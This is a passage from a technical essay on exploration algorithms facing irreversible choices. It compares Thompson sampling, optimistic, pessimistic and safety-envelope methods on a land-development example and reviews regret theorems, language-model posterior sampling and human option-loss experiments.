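which gives 1.2/0.64 = 1.875. The exact planner surveys and earns 4.4. Even the posterior-mean planner does slightly better than Thompson sampling here, with 2. Both develop on the same beliefs, but Thompson sampling sometimes does it later.

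The agent's own estimates hide the problem. Its plan looks worth 10 after a good draw and 0 after a bad one, for an average of 6. An owner who knew the truth from the start would earn that average, but the agent's draw is independent of the true state of the valley. Ortega and Braun describe the difference as one of order, in that a Bayesian planner averages over the possible worlds before picking the best action, whereas Thompson sampling picks the best action for one world at a time.

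Ortega and Braun nonetheless defend Thompson sampling as more than a rule of thumb. An agent that can't compute the optimal policy is uncertain which policy is best, and they argue that random draws are a proper way to represent that uncertainty. But the convergence result they rely on requires, roughly, that the agent can recover from its early mistakes.

### Why the size of the loss makes no difference

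Suppose a bad development loses 1,000 instead of 10. Developing now then has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −394. But the best action under each hypothesis is unchanged, so Thompson sampling still develops with probability 0.6 in the first period. It draws a hypothesis according to its probability and takes the best action under that hypothesis, so a payoff affects the choice only if it changes which action is best under some hypothesis.

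| Method | News, loss of 10 | No news, loss of 10 | News, loss of 1,000 | No news, loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior-mean planning | 2 | 2 | 5.4 | 0 |
| QMDP | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 3.36 | 1.875 | −234 | −369 |
| Exact planning | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

With the larger loss, the average payoff is so low that posterior-mean planning holds back from committing. In the news version, it earns as much as the exact planner. Thompson sampling is the only method in the table that loses money.

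The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the loss is 10 but the odds are poor. If the chance of +10 is 0.45, developing loses money on average, but Thompson sampling still does it 45% of the time. In the news version, it earns an average of 1.78, against 4.05 for posterior-mean planning. If the chance is below 1/11, the owner would do better never developing than using Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling beats posterior-mean planning in the news version only when the chance of +10 is between 0.5 and 10/11, where posterior-mean planning wrongly develops every time.

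If waiting brings only the single report that is right 90% of the time, the exact planner abandons the project if that report is unfavourable. Thompson sampling still develops the project with probability 1/7 in each later period, so it will probably do so within five periods and almost surely will eventually. Overall, it earns about 2.3, compared with 4.5 for the exact planner.

Nearly all of this loss comes from irreversibility. If the owner can undo development for free and still learns the truth after one period, Thompson sampling earns 5.52, against a best possible 5.6. Even if the owner could learn the truth only by developing, Thompson sampling would still earn 5.25, because drawing the good hypothesis leads the owner to try development, which reveals the truth. This resembles an ordinary bandit, where the agent learns about an arm by pulling it.

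### How often to draw again

In the no-news valley, a new draw each period gives the owner another chance to develop by mistake, so drawing less often might seem safer. The usual reason for keeping a draw is that drawing too often does a different kind of harm in problems that take several steps to solve.

Ortega and Braun give an example with two equally likely worlds. In one, the agent gets a reward by taking action A $k$ times in a row, and a single B sends it back to the start. The other world is the same with A and B swapped. The agent learns nothing until it has taken the same action $k$ times in a row. An optimal agent repeats one action and knows which world it is in after $k$ steps. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step chooses A or B with equal probability each time, so it needs about $2^k$ actions to get $k$ in a row. For $k = 20$, that is about a million actions instead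 of 20.

One suggested fix is to draw a new sample only every $k$ steps. The agent then takes the same action throughout the first $k$ steps and learns the truth as quickly as the optimal agent. But choosing $k$ requires some idea of how far away the reward is, and that distance might grow. In a variant where $k$ increases with the square root of the time elapsed, the optimal agent still succeeds within 100 steps, while an agent that draws at every step usually never succeeds.

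*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) analyses a similar problem with episodes. The agent starts at one end of a chain of $L$ states, and the other end holds either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step along the chain gives a tiny negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point without penalty. An agent that makes a new draw in every state takes on the order of $2^L$ episodes to reach the end. If it keeps one draw for the whole episode, it needs two episodes on average, and the Bayes-optimal agent gets there in the first. Walking part of the way and then leaving isn't the best plan under either hypothesis, so an agent that keeps its draw never does it.

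In both examples the agent can start again, so drawing too often wastes time but does no lasting harm. In the valley, keeping each draw for longer doesn't help much. The probability of developing in the first period is 0.6 whatever the interval between draws. If the owner keeps each draw for ten periods, earnings fall from 1.875 to 1.39 in the no-news version and from 3.36 to 2.04 in the news version, where an owner who drew the bad hypothesis goes on ignoring good news. When the possible loss is 1,000, drawing less often reduces the expected loss in the no-news version from 369 to 275, but only by postponing the mistake.

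### When information goes out of date

Thompson sampling also ignores how long information will stay useful. This matters when the environment changes over time.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) illustrates this with two coins. At each step the agent tosses one of them and earns $1 for heads. The first coin is known to land heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and at every step there is a 99% chance that a new coin from the bag replaces it. One toss shows which kind of coin it is, but a new coin will probably have replaced it by the next step. The best policy is to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents per step on average. Thompson sampling draws "always heads" for the second coin about half the time and then tosses that coin, so it earns at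 most 75 cents per step on average.

Thompson sampling does much worse when there are many coins like the second one and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. With enough coins, it will nearly always sample at least one as "always heads" and toss it, though that coin is almost certainly worthless. It therefore earns at most 2 cents per step instead of 99. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap can be made arbitrarily close to the maximum of $1. They also consider six earlier variants designed for changing environments, which track the changes in different ways but all still toss the second coin some of the time.

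Their alternative, predictive sampling, changes what the agent draws. At each step it does the following.

1. Draw a whole sequence of future rewards from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Work out the expected next reward of each action, as if that sequence were going to happen.
3. Take the action with the highest expected next reward.

The sequence is weak evidence about the second coin's next toss, because a different coin will probably produce the later tosses. If the agent has no useful evidence from earlier tosses, a future that begins with heads raises the chance of heads on the next toss only from 0.5 to 0.505. That is far below 0.99, so the agent always tosses the first coin. If the second coin were rarely replaced, the agent could learn a lot about it from the sequence and would sometimes try it.

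Liu and colleagues prove that predictive sampling is nearly optimal in the bandit where Thompson sampling does almost as badly as possible. When nothing changes over time, the two methods behave identically.

So predictive sampling probably wouldn't help in the valley. It is a method for bandit problems, and the valley isn't one, because developing it removes the choice. In the most natural extension to the valley, a drawn future would fully reveal the payoff from development, because that payoff never changes. The agent would therefore still develop with probability 0.6. Predictive sampling accounts for information that will stop being useful, but not for the loss of a choice.

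### Language models as posterior samplers

Until recently, researchers had studied posterior sampling mostly in theory or in small problems, because it is hard to represent beliefs about a complicated world and sample from them. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) divide posterior sampling among three language models. One reads a written summary of what the agent knows and doesn't know, and writes a plausible hypothesis. Another chooses actions as if that hypothesis were true. A third revises the summary after each episode. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents this design as a template for other agents.

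They tried it on five tasks, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

- **A bandit with five arms.** One arm paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. Over 100 pulls, the agent had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling, but only when the model that wrote the hypotheses ran at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. At lower settings it mostly favoured whichever arm had done best so far.
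- **Customer service.** The agent had 20 turns to solve a simulated customer's problem, and could ask a question or suggest a solution on each turn. It did far better than other language-model agents when its initial list of possible causes was sure to include the right one. Without that guarantee, the others did not significantly outperform it.
- **RiverSwim.** The agent could take a tiny reward near the start or swim against a current towards a much larger one. In a version with three states, it failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary posterior sampling with OpenAI's o1-mini. It ran into trouble again on a longer river.
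- **A combination lock.** The agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits, with feedback on each digit. It explored the 720 possible codes more effectively than the other language-model agents.
- **Wordle.** The agent had six attempts to find a five-letter word. Replacing GPT-4o with the stronger DeepSeek-R1 in the best competing agent did not give that agent a significant advantage over posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

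None of the prompts told the agent to explore, so its exploration came from the algorithm. The posterior-sampling agent had only 20 to 40 runs per task. The models are also well behind today's, so current ones may not have the same planning failures on the longer river.

None of the five tasks contained an irreversible choice whose effects lasted beyond an episode. The bandit's arms were always available, and the river, the lock and Wordle reset for each new episode. A bad guess used up one of a limited number of attempts but never made the right answer unavailable. The customer-service task didn't model lasting damage from a wrong solution. So the results are good evidence that posterior sampling can help a language-model agent explore, but they don't test whether such an agent would commit too early.

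Some of the tasks do offer the agent an action like the valley's survey. A strict posterior sampler would draw one diagnosis of the customer's problem and suggest the matching solution, without ever asking a question. In Wordle it would only guess words that could still be right, although human players sometimes guess a word they know is wrong because it tests more letters. In both tasks the agent can still learn from failed guesses, which do much less harm than a failed development.

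### People and options that vanish

Psychologists use Thompson sampling as a model of how people choose. *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task* (Navarro, Tran and Baz, 2018, *Computational Brain & Behavior*) tested whether the model still fits when people can lose options by neglecting them.

Participants played three games, each with six options and 50 clicks to earn as many points as they could. For some participants, all the options stayed available. For others, each option had a counter that started at 15, fell by one whenever they clicked a different option, and reset to 15 when they clicked that one. If the counter reached zero, the option disappeared for the rest of the game. The average rewards were fixed for some participants and drifted slowly or quickly for others. The first experiment had 400 participants and capped rewards at 99 points. The second had 300 participants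 and no cap, so one option could become worth far more points than the rest.

The researchers compared people with a model that chose by Thompson sampling and tracked each option's reward using a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. They gave the model the true amounts of noise and drift rather than fitting it to people's choices, and averaged 500 simulated runs.

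When options couldn't vanish, the model matched people closely, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 between its rate of good choices and theirs. A good choice meant one of the two options with the highest expected reward at that moment. When options could vanish, the correlation was still high, at 0.83 to 0.96, but people made good choices less often than the model and switched between options more. By the end of a game, people typically had three or four options left, while the model had one or two.

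The threat of losing options also went with a lower rate of good choices towards the end of the game:

| Rewards | Experiment 1, options stay | Experiment 1, options can vanish | Experiment 2, options stay | Experiment 2, options can vanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 96% | 82% | 93% | 82% |
| Slow drift | 68% | 54% | 75% | 60% |
| Fast drift | 50% | 41% | 70% | 53% |

Part of this drop comes from the measure, which counts an option as one of the best two even after it has vanished. The model's performance fell too, but people did worse than the model under the same rules, so the measure doesn't explain the whole difference.

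The model loses options because Thompson sampling takes no account of the counters. It clicks each option with the estimated probability that the option is currently the best. This kind of omission does a lot of harm in the valley, but here it seems to have done little, because an option that had gone 15 clicks without being chosen was usually a poor one and the game was short. People took the counters into account and still earned less, so keeping more options open than Thompson sampling does isn't always an improvement. Navarro and colleagues didn't compare either people or the model with an exact planner, though, and they don't claim that the model is the right standard for the task.

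It is also unclear whether people were responding to the actual value of keeping options. That value should be higher when rewards drift, since a poor option may become a good one. In the first experiment, people kept slightly more options on average as the drift increased, from 4.6 with fixed rewards to 5.2 with fast drift. The second experiment found no such pattern. People were also more likely than the model to click an option as its counter fell. This tendency grew gradually, starting at the highest counter values, when the option was in no immediate danger.

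Navarro and colleagues suggest several reasons why people kept more options than the model did. People may simply dislike losing options, or may overestimate how much the rewards will change. They may also know that they can't plan very far ahead, and keep spare options as a hedge. People kept fewer options in later games, though never as few as the model. The researchers suggest that the model might fit people's choices better if it received an extra reward for choosing an option that was about to expire, which would effectively be a preservation term.

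## When do Thompson sampling's guarantees hold, and what do they leave out?

Thompson sampling does badly in the valley, yet theorists have proved strong guarantees for it. Most of these guarantees assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. The rest compare the agent only with what it could still achieve after its mistakes.

### Low regret when mistakes are temporary

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by how fast its regret grows. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. If regret is linear, the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step on average.

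In a bandit, a bad pull lowers the reward only on that pull, and Thompson sampling's expected regret grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls. In a decision process that resets after each episode, a mistake can affect later steps, but only until the episode ends.

Without resets, the proofs need some other limit on the harm a mistake can do. *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) surveys the conditions researchers have used. A common one is that the process is weakly communicating, which means the agent can get from any state to any other, except perhaps for some states that it will eventually leave for good whatever it does.

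In *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes*, Ouyang, Gagrani and colleagues (2017) prove a regret bound under this condition. Their agent draws a new hypothesis when the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled since the last draw, or when the current episode reaches a length limit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its expected regret after $T$ steps is at most on the order of $HS\sqrt{AT}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $H$ is an upper bound on how much more total reward the agent can expect from starting in the best state rather than the worst. Running the agent 100 times longer therefore raises the bound on total regret about tenfold.

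*Thompson Sampling for Learning Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (Gopalan and Mannor, 2014) shows that, with high probability, the number of suboptimal choices grows only logarithmically with time. The proof requires the agent to keep returning to a particular starting state.

The valley meets none of these conditions. Development is permanent, and the undeveloped valley isn't a state that the owner is bound to leave.

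### Recoverability

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) replaces these conditions with a more general one called recoverability. The agent has a countable list of hypotheses that includes the truth. The hypotheses don't have to be Markov decision processes, and the agent may see only part of the environment.

Recoverability compares two agents that both know the truth. One acts optimally from the start. The other follows the worst possible policy until time $t$ and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects at time $t$ disappears as $t$ grows:

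$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[V^*(h_t)]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[V^*(h_t)]\,\Big|\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and $V^*(h_t)$ is the highest discounted value an agent can still achieve after that history. The paper rescales values so that a constant reward of 1 per step always has value 1.

Suppose developing the valley pays +1 or −1 per period forever. If it pays +1, the valley is recoverable, because an owner who has delayed can still develop it and earn 1 per period from then on. If it pays −1, the valley isn't recoverable, because an owner who has developed it can expect −1 per period, compared with 0 for an owner who never did, and that difference doesn't shrink with time.

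According to the theorem, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the agent's effective horizon grows more slowly than time. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry nearly all of the remaining discount weight. With the valley's discount factor of 0.9, for example, 99% of the weight falls within 44 steps.

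A constant discount factor satisfies the discounting condition but makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose the owner could restore a badly developed valley after one period of losses. However late that period came, it would account for a tenth of the remaining discount weight, so the valley would not count as recoverable. If the effective horizon grows over time, the same delay matters less and less. Leike and colleagues give the example of discount weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, whose horizon grows roughly with the square root of time. With a growing horizon, every weakly communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable.

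Recoverability is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. In the restorable valley with news, Thompson sampling would lose at most a period or so and then act correctly. But when an environment isn't recoverable, even an agent that knows the truth can have linear regret, because regret is undiscounted and an agent that discounts the future may accept a permanent loss for a quick gain.

### Optimal from here on

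Leike and colleagues' other theorem doesn't need recoverability. It says that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, or

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $\pi$ is now the Thompson sampling policy. Both values start from $h_t$, the history that the agent itself has produced. The comparison is with the best policy from the agent's current position, which may be a poor one.

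The proof works because the agent keeps testing its hypotheses. The probability of the true hypothesis never falls to zero. If another hypothesis also keeps some probability, the agent will sooner or later draw it again and follow the policy that would be optimal if it were true. If the hypothesis is wrong about the results, it loses probability. Eventually, the remaining hypotheses are nearly right about the effects of the policies the agent follows when it draws them, so those policies are nearly optimal from then on.

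An agent in a trap easily passes this test, because when every action is equally bad, every action is optimal. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case one contains something valuable.

The test can therefore favor a policy that earns less on average. In the no-news valley with a possible loss of 1,000, Thompson sampling earns −369 on average. It still passes the test by being asymptotically optimal, because it almost surely develops eventually and then has no better choice available. An owner who never develops or surveys earns 0 but fails the test, because in the good case a gain of 10 always remains available.

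### The fork

Adelman and colleagues separate the losses an agent can still avoid from those it can't. In their example, an agent chooses branch A or branch B in the first period, receives no reward for that period, and can never switch. Branch B is in fact better and gives a reward of 1 per period. In branch A, one action gives a reward of 0 and another gives 0.5.

An agent that is almost certain A is the better branch will almost certainly sample that hypothesis and choose A. The first reward there reveals the mistake. From then on the agent always takes the best action still available, which pays 0.5, but it falls another 0.5 behind the optimal policy every period, so its regret is linear.

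At any period $n$, total regret has three parts.

- **Past loss** is the reward that the agent has already missed.
- **State loss** is the difference between the best value available from the state that an optimal agent would have reached and the best value available from the state that the agent did reach.
- **Residual regret** is the difference between the best value available from the agent's actual state and what the agent will in fact earn.

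With a discount factor of 0.9, the state loss in the fork is 10 − 5 = 5, and residual regret is zero from the third period at the latest.

Thompson sampling's regret in the valley can be split the same way, again treating the payoff as a stream of +1 or −1 per period. In the news version, its expected regret is 6 − 3.36 = 2.64. After the first period, 0.48 of that is past loss and 2.16 is state loss, both measured in today's values. Residual regret is zero because an owner who still has a choice now knows the truth. The exact planner's regret of 0.6 is all past loss. Thompson sampling does slightly better than the exact planner on the first period's reward alone.

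In the no-news version, Thompson sampling's expected residual regret is 4.125 at the start, 1.65 after one period and 0.66 after two. The owner never learns anything before developing, so the regret goes to zero only because the owner is less and less likely to have a choice left.

Adelman and colleagues warned in the abstract of their May 2024 version that the standard definition of regret isn't always suitable for evaluating a policy. In a later version, with references up to 2026, they put the three-way split and the fork in an appendix and credit the measure behind residual regret to earlier work by Zhou and colleagues (2021).

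The main result of that later version is that Thompson sampling's expected residual regret goes to zero exponentially fast. The proof assumes that any action can lead from any state to any other, which rules out forks and traps. It also assumes that the agent's observations distinguish the hypotheses whatever the agent does, which rules out the no-news valley.

### Regret that no planner could avoid

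Linear regret in the fork doesn't show that the agent planned badly. No agent can find out which branch is better before choosing, so even a Bayes-optimal agent has to guess. If it were almost certain that A was better, it would choose A and make the same mistake if B was in fact better.

To see how much of the regret is avoidable, suppose the right branch yields a reward of 1 per period, the wrong one yields 0.5, and the agent gives A a 0.6 chance of being right. A Bayes-optimal agent chooses A, and its expected regret is 0.2 per period. Thompson sampling chooses A with probability 0.6, so it is right 52% of the time and its expected regret is 0.24 per period. Both agents have linear regret, and only 0.04 per period of Thompson sampling's regret is avoidable.

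Now suppose the agent can wait at the fork for one period and learn which branch is right. The Bayes-optimal agent waits, loses one period's reward and has no further regret. Thompson sampling never waits, because waiting isn't the best action under either hypothesis. It still loses 0.24 per period on average, and all of that loss beyond one period's reward is now avoidable.

The Bayes-optimal value is therefore the right benchmark for whether an agent has misvalued information or an option, because a Bayes-optimal agent starts with the same beliefs. The comparison for Thompson sampling in the valley follows.

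| Valley | Thompson sampling's regret | Bayes-optimal regret | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2.64 | 0.6 | 2.04 |
| No news, survey available | 4.125 | 1.6 | 2.525 |
| No news, no survey | 4.125 | 4 | 0.125 |

Thompson sampling behaves the same way and has the same regret in the last two rows. Almost all of that regret is bad luck when there is no survey, but most of it comes from not using the survey when one is available.

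The two measures can also disagree when nothing is irreversible. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1. Exactly one of the other arms gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 100 other arms, the known arm gives 0.99, and the discount factor is 0.9. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the known arm, for a present value of 9.9. Thompson sampling tries the other arms one by one until it finds the best, so its present value is only about 1. Yet the Bayes-optimal agent has linear regret, because it gets 0.01 less than the best arm would give on every pull. Its undiscounted regret overtakes Thompson sampling's after about 5,000 pulls.

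Here Thompson sampling gives up far too much for information, whereas in the valley it skips a worthwhile survey. It can make either mistake because it never compares the benefit of information with what it gives up to get it.

Leike and colleagues also note that Thompson sampling can come very close to the Bayes-optimal value if the agent's hypotheses include the Bayesian mixture, a hypothetical environment that behaves exactly as the agent's overall beliefs predict. When the agent draws the mixture, it follows the mixture's best policy, which is the Bayes-optimal one. In the no-news valley, an owner who gave the mixture a probability of 0.99 would nearly always survey, and would earn about 4.38 out of a possible 4.4. But finding the mixture's best policy requires solving the planning problem that Thompson sampling is meant to avoid.

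### Agents that must try everything

Thompson sampling's guarantee is only about averages. The probability of a serious mistake goes to zero, but such mistakes may never stop. Leike and colleagues give an example in which a better route might open at some unknown date. The route might have opened since the agent last found it closed, so the agent keeps checking forever, losing a little reward each time.

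A stricter standard, strong asymptotic optimality, requires the agent's shortfall from the best policy available to go to zero with probability 1 in every environment on its list. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider a list containing every environment that a computer could simulate. They prove that if an agent meets the standard on this list, then with probability 1 any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

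An event is "accessible" here if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least a certain probability. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't reach "heaven", meaning nearly maximal rewards forever.

The proof starts by supposing that the agent tries some course of action only finitely many times. The agent's list of possible environments also includes one that is identical to the real one until the agent tries that course of action once more, after which rewards are maximal forever. Because the agent never makes that extra attempt, it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, it repeatedly passes up the chance to get maximal rewards, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely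 often if the situation for it keeps coming up.

If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving 500 separate attempts is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Over infinitely many attempts, it is zero. The only alternative to eventual destruction is that the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this being incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to become unable to destroy itself.

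The same argument applies to the valley. Suppose a survey has shown that development would lose money. A strongly asymptotically optimal owner with an unrestricted list of hypotheses must still develop eventually, unless somebody takes away the option, because under one of those hypotheses the survey result stops being true after some later date, and the owner can check only by developing.

It is less clear how the theorem applies to Thompson sampling, which isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weak asymptotic optimality, which requires only that the shortfall averaged over time goes to zero. They describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike and colleagues had left that question open. Cohen and colleagues also say that Thompson sampling tries everything in any case, but that can only be true if its list of hypotheses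 is very broad. In the valley example, which has two hypotheses, Thompson sampling never tries the survey, and it never develops the valley once it has learned that development would lose money.

The theorem also gives no time limit, so we can infer little from it about what an agent will do in any particular period. But it shows that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent that can be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor instead.

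### Why a Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring

The theorem generally doesn't apply to Bayes-optimal agents because they aren't asymptotically optimal. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that plans exactly by Bayes' rule over all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues use a simplified version of AIXI to show why such an agent may stop exploring.

The agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. It assigns probability 1/2 to that date never coming and 1/4 to the risky action giving 1 from the start. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are again rescaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1.

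At the start, trying the risky action once is worth at least 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875. That is more than the 0.5 from always playing safe, so the agent explores. But suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the risky action will ever give a reward is then 1 in 103. Another attempt would be worth at most 0.455, so the agent plays safe from then on.

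If the risky action starts giving reward at step 200, the agent never finds out and loses half of the possible reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. A Thompson sampling agent would keep trying the risky action at longer and longer intervals and would eventually find out. But if each attempt carried a fixed risk of destruction and the risky action never gave any reward, the Thompson sampling agent would almost surely be destroyed.

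A Bayes-optimal agent can still fall into a trap if its prior is bad enough. Leike and colleagues cite an earlier result that a particularly bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow almost any policy that earns some reward. This is part of their case for judging agents by standards that don't depend on the prior. In the valley, an owner whose prior gives +10 a 0.95 chance will develop without asking for a survey. If the true chance is 0.6, developing is worth 2, while asking for a survey would have been worth 4.4. Comparing this owner with the Bayes-optimal value under the same prior would show no loss, because the error is in the prior, not the planning.

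## Does optimism or pessimism treat irreversible choices better?

Thompson sampling acts on a hypothesis drawn at random, while other methods choose one deliberately. An optimistic agent plans for the best world it still considers plausible, and a pessimistic agent plans for the worst. In the valley example, the optimist develops without first learning whether it should, and the pessimist isn't willing to give up anything to learn this.

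### Optimism

The best-known optimistic methods use upper confidence bounds. In a bandit, the agent gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest one. A common score for arm $a$ at pull $t$ is

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. The second term is a margin for error that shrinks as the agent learns about the arm.

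In the earlier example, the three arms have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 pulls, 400 of 1,000, and 1 of 3. Their scores are about 0.72, 0.52 and 2.58, so the agent pulls the third arm. If that arm goes on succeeding a third of the time, its score drops below the first arm's after about 100 pulls, and the agent switches back. By then it has had about 26 fewer successes than it would have expected from the first arm. The usual argument for optimism is that the agent gains if its guess is right and soon notices and corrects the mistake if it is wrong.

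In larger problems, the agent can add an exploration bonus to the reward of any action it has rarely tried. Or it can choose the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable plausible hypothesis. Thompson sampling is similar to this second approach, but it draws the hypothesis at random from the posterior.

Optimism would be ideal if the valley's owner could undo development for free and could learn the truth only by developing. The optimist would develop, stop if the result was bad, and earn the best possible average of 5.6.

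When development is permanent, the same reasoning fails. Developing at once is the best choice in the best plausible world, so the optimist does that and earns 2 in both versions. It learns that a guess was wrong only after it can no longer change course. If a bad development would lose 1,000, the optimist still develops, for an expected payoff of −394. This is even worse than Thompson sampling, which sometimes draws the bad hypothesis and then doesn't develop.

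An exploration bonus based on how often an action has been tried doesn't solve this, because it doesn't account for whether the action can be undone. Nobody has developed the valley, so developing it gets a bonus, and so does the survey.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe a setting in which early exploration can lead to infinite expected regret. For each input, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy trained beforehand. Committing earns at most 1 and is worthwhile on the most familiar input, but its reward can fall steadily and without limit as inputs become less familiar. If the inputs vary so widely that their average distance from the most familiar one is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret, however well it behaves afterwards. Standard bandit algorithms commit early because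 they start by pulling every arm once.

### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a pessimistic agent with an adjustable setting $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The agent lists its hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then follows the policy

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu,$$

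where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of hypotheses it kept and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if hypothesis $\nu$ is true. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives an optimist.

With $\beta$ at 0.95, the pessimistic owner keeps both hypotheses, so the worst case is −10 for developing the valley and 0 for leaving it alone. In the version with news, the owner therefore waits. The news rules out one hypothesis, and the owner then decides correctly and earns 5.4.

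In the no-news version, surveying has a worst case of −1, because in the bad world the owner pays the fee and gains nothing. The pessimist would therefore refuse a survey at any fee above zero. It neither surveys nor develops, and earns 0. This keeps its options open, but it puts no value on the information that would make them useful. QMDP earns the same amounts in both versions, but does so because it assumes it will learn the truth for free.

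Pessimism also overreacts to small risks. If a bad development lost only 0.01, the pessimist would still never develop in the no-news version, although developing would be worth nearly 6. In the reversible valley where only developing reveals the truth, the pessimist would refuse to risk one bad period and earn 0 instead of 5.6. Its caution depends heavily on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is below 0.6, it keeps only the good hypothesis, so it develops at once.

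Planning for the worst does not always favour inaction either. It does in the valley because leaving the land alone is safe under both hypotheses. In the OECD manual's climate example, waiting can also cause permanent damage, so planning for the worst may favour acting.

Minimax regret, another worst-case rule, does better in the valley. It picks the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. The survey's regret is 2 in the good case and 1 in the bad case, while developing at once and never developing can each have a regret of 10. The owner therefore surveys and earns 4.4 on average. But the rule ignores probabilities. If the chance of +10 were 0.95, it would still choose the survey, worth 7.55, over developing at once, worth 9.

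### Optimism where mistakes are cheap

Kosoy has proposed combining the two attitudes, so that an agent is optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about uncertainty it can resolve only with a large loss. She doesn't expect this to give the Bayes-optimal plan, but thinks it may come close enough.

Her more specific version is the "expanding safety envelope". Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that would be safe in each state if that hypothesis were true. An action is safe if it doesn't reduce what a very patient agent could earn in the long run. Each list must include at least one action that is optimal in the long run. The agent then proceeds as follows.

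1. It finds the actions that are safe under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If it reaches a state with no such action, the method fails.
2. It chooses among those actions at random until it has settled into some set of states and learned what the actions do there.
3. It rules out the hypotheses that conflict with what it has seen. With fewer hypotheses left, more actions may now be safe under all of them.
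4. It repeats the process with the larger set of actions, until it has found enough of them to follow an optimal policy or can make no further progress.

In the no-news valley, waiting and surveying are safe under both hypotheses, but developing is safe only under the good one. The agent therefore waits or surveys with equal probability each period. A favourable survey rules out the bad hypothesis and makes development safe. The plan's value $V$ satisfies $V=0.5\times4.4+0.5\times0.9\,V$, so $V=4$.

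| Method | News, loss of 10 | No news, loss of 10 | News, loss of 1,000 | No news, loss of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 2 | 2 | −394 | −394 |
| Pessimism | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Expanding safety envelope | 5.4 | 4 | 5.4 | 4 |
| Exact planning | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The envelope does well here because a safe action happens to be informative. Its choice doesn't depend on whether the information is worth the fee, since a single fee is negligible to a very patient agent. It would commission the survey even at a fee of 6, when developing at once would be better, and it would wait forever if no survey were available.

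Kosoy argues that an agent can efficiently check in advance whether the method will work for a given list of hypotheses. If it won't, the agent could look for the most probable subset of hypotheses for which it works. In a valley with neither news nor a survey, that subset contains only the good hypothesis, so the agent would develop the valley even though it could lose 1,000.

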